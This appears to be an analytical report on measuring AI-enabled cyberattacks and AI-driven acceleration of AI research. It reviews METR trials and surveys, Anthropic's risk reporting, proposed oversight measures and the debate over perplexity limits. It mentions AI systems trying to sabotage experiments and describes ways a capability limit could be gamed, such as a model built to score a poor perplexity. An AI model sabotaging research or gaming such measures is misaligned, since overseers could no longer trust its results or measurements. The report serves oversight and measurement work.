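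Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 67.3% of attackers' accounts used Claude to prepare, by writing malicious software or doing similar work, while only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had broken into. Over the year, use shifted somewhat toward activity inside victims' networks. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the last six. The typical account used 16 techniques in both periods.

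The rise from 33% to 56% is evidence that some attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but it doesn't measure how many attacks AI enables. Anthropic chose the 832 accounts from those it had banned because it had enough detail about their techniques. This selection probably favors heavy users. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

The share of riskier accounts could rise solely because Anthropic changed which accounts it documented. Suppose it documented 50 riskier accounts and 100 low-risk ones in the first half of the year. In the second half, its staff concentrated on serious cases and documented 50 riskier accounts but only 40 low-risk ones. The riskier share would rise from 33% to 56%, even though the number of dangerous users had not changed.

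Estimating the total number of attackers from the 832 accounts would also require knowing what share of malicious users Anthropic detects. The total would be twice the number it found if it detects half of them, and twenty times that number if it detects 5%. Anthropic can't know this share, because it doesn't see the accounts it misses. It also doesn't see attackers who use another company's model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. Attackers have a reason to move to such models after a ban, so Anthropic's count could fall while AI-assisted attacks increased.

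### Two readings of the flat attack figures

Attack times have stayed flat while disclosures have more than doubled. Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations, but say the records are not yet enough to distinguish between them.

One explanation is that defenders have kept up. When a vendor finds and fixes a flaw in its own code before anyone else knows about it, the fix adds a CVE record but the flaw helps attackers less. Vendors' own records grew fastest in 2026, which fits this explanation. VulnCheck also thinks that early access to the strongest models helps defenders more than attackers. In that case, AI might have made attackers faster too, with defenders offsetting the gain. But the explanation works better for large vendors than for open-source projects, where most bulk reports remain unfixed, and it can't account for organizations that install fixes late.

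The other explanation is that attackers don't yet use AI on a large scale, or use it where these records don't show it. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents, despite several confirmed incidents. The accounts Anthropic banned mostly used AI to prepare attacks. Time to exploit covers only attacks that use software flaws. Attackers got in through such flaws in 32% of the break-ins covered by Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Another 11% began with voice phishing, in which attackers phone employees and trick them into giving access. If AI made those calls ten times as productive, data on software flaws wouldn't show it.

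AI already makes faster attacks possible. In tests, Mythos Preview built working exploits for web browsers from public patches within hours. Z.ai released GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, in August 2026. In Anthropic's tests, it produced complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Before that release, attackers could not have used a model this capable unless they had access to a restricted one. Lbath and colleagues' attack times cover only flaws published up to mid-July, so they can't show whether attackers have used this capability.

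## What data would an observer need, and who holds them?

The most direct way to measure how AI affects researchers' speed is to let some people use it, withhold it from others and time both. In METR's early-2025 experiment, open-source programmers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* called the method promising as an early warning that AI was automating AI research. By February 2026, METR no longer trusted the method's results.

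### Why METR could not repeat its trial

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Coding agents had spread by then, and more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. In a survey, 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Some people did not finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one programmer completed none of them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more people to refuse. Time records became less reliable too, because people often worked on something else while an agent was running.

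Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of a programmer's 100 tasks and 70% on the other 30, and all tasks are equally long. The true saving is 28%. If the programmer withholds 20 of those 30 tasks from a trial, the trial measures a saving of 17.5%. A year later, better models save 90% on the same 30 tasks, and the programmer withholds all of them. The true saving has risen to 34%, but a second trial measures 10%. Repeated trials could therefore show the saving shrinking while it was growing.

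METR is considering other designs. Short, intensive experiments with higher pay should reduce refusals. Assigning AI by person instead of by task would stop participants from choosing tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would be worse at detecting small effects. Giving everyone the same task also removes the choice, as METR did in its pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, where both groups had a model.

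An observer would need totals even with a clean trial. Such a trial measures how long people take to finish tasks lasting hours or days. How fast a company's models improve also depends on its compute, its hiring and the ideas it chooses to test, all of which a trial of individual tasks holds constant.

### Speed and value

Surveys are cheaper than trials and don't require anyone to give up AI. METR asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

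AI can increase the speed of work more than its value because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours on an analysis that would have taken 45 without AI, and 10 hours on an interactive chart that would have taken 75. These 40 hours of work would have taken 120 without AI, so the researcher is 3 times as fast. But the chart is only worth as much as 15 hours of the researcher's usual work, so the gain in value is 60/40, or 1.5 times. METR suspects that people asked about productivity tend to report speed instead of value.

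Asked the same question about three dates, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. They gave all three answers at one time, the first from memory, so the figures are not repeated measurements. Programmers in the 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect even on work they had just done. METR would like to ask the same people again, which would show whether those who forecast 2.5 later report it.

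The sample may not be representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know about the errors in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents gave answers of 10 or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could see public results of two of these respondents' work, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or staff who study productivity.

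### What companies could record

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. Four mainly concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. The table shows the other ten, which relate more directly to the pace of research and AI's part in it.

| Measure | What it would reveal | Who holds the data | How it could mislead |
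|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of research skills | How close AI is to doing research tasks alone | Companies, and outsiders for released models | Tests leave out vague goals and long projects |
| Trials of people, AI, and both together | Whether people still add anything | Whoever runs the trial | Results depend on the people and tasks |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | How fast methods improve | Companies, and outsiders roughly | Better data also lowers it |
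| Staff reports of productivity | Which tasks AI speeds up | Companies | People misjudge gains and forget tasks that AI has taken over |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether AI shapes the direction of research | Companies | Staff may understate AI's part |
| Researchers' use of time | Whether people now direct and check AI instead of coding | Companies, through tracking software | Software misses thinking away from the screen |
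| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether fewer people can do the work | Companies, and outsiders through LinkedIn | Headcount also follows funding |
| Division of compute | How much compute runs AI on internal work | Companies | A small share can hide a large increase |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether money moves from people to machines | Companies | Chip prices and salaries also change it |
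| List of actions AI may take without approval | How much companies let AI do alone | Companies | Permission does not show use |

The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes to compute. A company that spends $2 billion on research staff and $6 billion on compute has a capital share of 75%. If chip prices rise by half and the company buys the same number, the share rises to 82% without any automation. If AI instead makes good researchers so valuable that their pay doubles, the share falls to 60%, even though AI is contributing more. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that AI can make people more valuable until it can replace them entirely, so a company may hire more researchers while it automates.

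Labor's share of spending could also replace a guess for the exponent on labor in growth accounting, since the two should roughly match. But analysts would need to know what the compute was for. If $4 billion of the company's compute spending went to training and $2 billion to experiments, staff account for 25% of all spending but 50% of spending on staff and experiments. An uplift of 3 multiplies research input by 1.3 if the exponent is 0.25 and by 1.7 if it is 0.5.

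An observer would need to know a company's total compute as well as how it is divided. If the share that runs AI on internal work rises from 5% to 10% while total compute triples, the compute used for that work grows sixfold. Records of researchers' time would be especially useful if they covered the period before AI, because Kwa had to guess what share of their time researchers spent coding then. A company that starts tracking time now can't recover that figure directly.

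### Three observers

How much an observer can learn depends on what data and experiments are available.

| Observer | Can detect | Can attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Has public data only | Large changes that last, usually late | Little beyond noting which events came at the same time |
| Also has a company's internal data | Changes in unreleased models, and in staff and compute | Can rule out some causes and estimate the rest by judgment |
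| Can also run experiments in the company | The effect of a tool on the teams that use it, even if the company's overall pace looks flat | The tool's effect on the work tested, but not effects that reach every team |

An observer with public data dates models by their release, so a change in the delay between internal use and release can look like a change in the rate of progress. Suppose a company gains 16 index points a year and shortens this delay from six months to three over one year. The models released during that year then reflect 15 months of progress, so the public series rises at 20 points a year, an apparent speed-up of 25%. If the delay instead grows from three months to six, the public series slows to 12 points a year. Brinsa reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic used the day a model became available to most employees, which avoids this problem.

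Internal data help an observer detect a speed-up more than they help identify its cause. Anthropic gave METR measurements of pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute, along with its own analyses of AI's effect. Mowshowitz quotes METR as calling this "unprecedented access". METR could rule out faster growth of training compute, but its figure of 80% for AI's share of the speed-up remained a subjective estimate. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

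An experiment could settle part of that argument. Suppose a company gives a new model to half of its research teams for two months, and the output of similar teams typically differs by a factor of about 1.6. Detecting a doubling of output 80% of the time would take about 10 teams in each group, while detecting a 20% gain would take about 120. Teams also share a pool of chips, so if those with the new model run more experiments and leave less compute for the rest, the gap between the groups will overstate the gain.

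METR worked from records and interviews at Anthropic and did not run an experiment that randomly assigned models to teams. Only the company could have made those assignments, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

### Evidence that Anthropic could shape

METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows that a company can give outsiders more access and still keep some control over what the public sees. The work included a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and an evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, which METR (2026) summarized in September.

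| METR's work | What Anthropic provided | What Anthropic controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February risk report | The survey questions, summaries of follow-ups with staff, and some results of its monitoring for acceleration | It could veto publication, but it removed nothing |
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and 10 business days of access to the model | It could review and edit METR's text |
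| Assessment of October 2026 | Scores for unreleased models, training measurements and about fifteen interviews | It could decline requests and redact, but METR could say where redactions mattered |

In the February report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. The model had nearly exhausted the company's autonomy tests, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

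METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several problems with this survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%. The survey's introduction told employees that their answers would help decide whether to rule out a higher safety level, and the heading above the question referred to capabilities the company did not expect to see.

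Five participants at first gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted each of them and later wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR criticized Anthropic for counting a missing answer as a negative one. Because Anthropic followed up only with people who gave worrying answers, it could correct misreadings that led them to overestimate the model, but not any that led the other 11 to underestimate it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed the five to change their answers, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

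METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. Opus 4.6 had been public for months without credible reports that it had automated a field of research, and METR's own tests also suggested that it could not. The public evidence supported the conclusion more than the internal survey did. METR also objected that the survey measured the wrong thing for detecting acceleration, because AI could speed up research greatly by doing all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. METR recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs over time.

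Redactions were the problem in the October assessment. METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could therefore see where evidence was missing, but could not tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

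### Measures that companies withhold or game

The evidence that would help most with attribution is often commercially sensitive, as it was in METR's October assessment. According to Anthropic, its most direct evidence that human research, not AI, produced the gains of Claude Mythos Preview is also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly" (quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*).

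Selective publication can create a trend. If a company's research output grows by 10% a quarter on average, with noise of 5 percentage points, and the company publishes only the better half of its quarters, readers will see an average of 14%. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong test results for marketing and recruitment, and think they may omit weak ones. A company may instead prefer a low figure if its safety policy sets a limit on AI-driven acceleration.

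Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive measures confidentially, possibly publishing only totals for the industry. These would protect individual companies but could hide a speed-up at one of them. Anthropic now publishes its estimate of the share of research that Claude leads, along with figures on how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute. It also plans to give evaluators from several organizations access similar to that of its own risk teams, so that they can check figures like these.

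### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about a measure that companies had usually kept secret. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. The model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to each possible next token. The average surprise, or loss, is

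loss = −(1/N)·Σ ln P(next token)

where N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e^loss, so a perplexity of 2 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for using perplexity to compare companies' models and to inform shared safety standards. He sees most other training methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. He proposed that companies adopt common limits on perplexity and other measures, and not cross a limit until their ability to monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone.

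According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019 and, since GPT-3.5, has tested models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The loss on that code fell from about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 (2.1) when models began to solve open mathematical problems. A series that began before AI could help much with research is rare and valuable.

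But OpenAI's perplexity series doesn't show one of the clearest changes of pace on record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. Reasoning models appeared during the flat period, and their gains came from later stages of training. An observer who followed only perplexity would have reported almost no progress while three of Epoch AI's four measures sped up.

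In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026) replied for the company and published its own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. His main example, given in the Rupture Brief, is that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The 15.5-point gap is about what Anthropic's own models used to gain in a year. Kaplan warned that companies under a limit on pretraining would turn to more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

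Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would remain under a limit on perplexity. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted scores on Epoch's index to the perplexity of the underlying model and the release date. At the same perplexity, models gained 6.9 points a year, or 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved. If the result also held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would cut the pace by about half. Ivanov doubts that it would hold if companies could improve their models only through later training and longer computation. They would probably put more effort into both, so progress could be faster than he estimated.

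Comparing companies is also difficult, because each measures loss on its own code. Even on the same text, loss depends on how a model divides the text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 250. The one that splits it into 250 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, and the one that splits it into 200 has a loss of 1.25. Ivanov avoided both problems by adjusting for tokenization and testing every model on the same new texts. Outsiders can do this for open-weight models, but for most others they would need the company's cooperation.

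Under a limit, a company would benefit from a poor score. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, because it gives the right token a probability of zero, but it could be extremely capable. An evaluator inside the company could look for such tricks, but one who sees only the published number could not. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI names no outside verifier in its essays on limits, whereas Kaplan's reply proposes embedding evaluators in AI companies.

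### What a usable series needs

A data series should begin long enough before AI could have affected it to establish the earlier trend. Most companies probably didn't start tracking researchers' time early enough, but they may be able to reconstruct part of the record from old calendars, code histories and logs of computing jobs.

The definition has to stay fixed, or the old and new definitions have to be used together for a period. For example, Anthropic uses its own models to judge which research Claude led. If it switches to a newer model, the share of research counted as Claude-led could change even if the work did not. Having each new model rate a sample of old work again would show how much of a change came from the switch.

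Measurements, including surveys, should be taken on a regular schedule rather than at product launches. A monthly score for the best model in internal use would avoid both the gaps between releases and changes in the delay before release. The results from Anthropic's staff do not form a series, because the methods changed. The February and March 2026 surveys used different questions, and in October, according to Brinsa, staff estimated their speed-up in informal polls by reacting to messages with emoji.

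Each measurement also needs a record of the inputs (research staff including contractors, training compute, experiment compute, and compute for running AI agents) and of any interruptions. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026. Without a record of that pause, a later analyst could mistake it for a slowdown in research and the recovery for an acceleration.

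To attribute a change to AI, an observer also needs a comparison group. A company could give each new model to half of its teams a month before the rest and keep the records. Older models can also serve as a comparison, since people who refuse to work without AI may accept last year's model. If METR repeated its fixed-task pilot with every generation and each made people 1.5 times as fast as the one before, four generations would make them about 5.1 times as fast. An independent error of about 10% in each comparison would leave that total uncertain by about 20%. The first comparison would still have to include people working without AI, which they may accept more readily for a single day than for half of their work.
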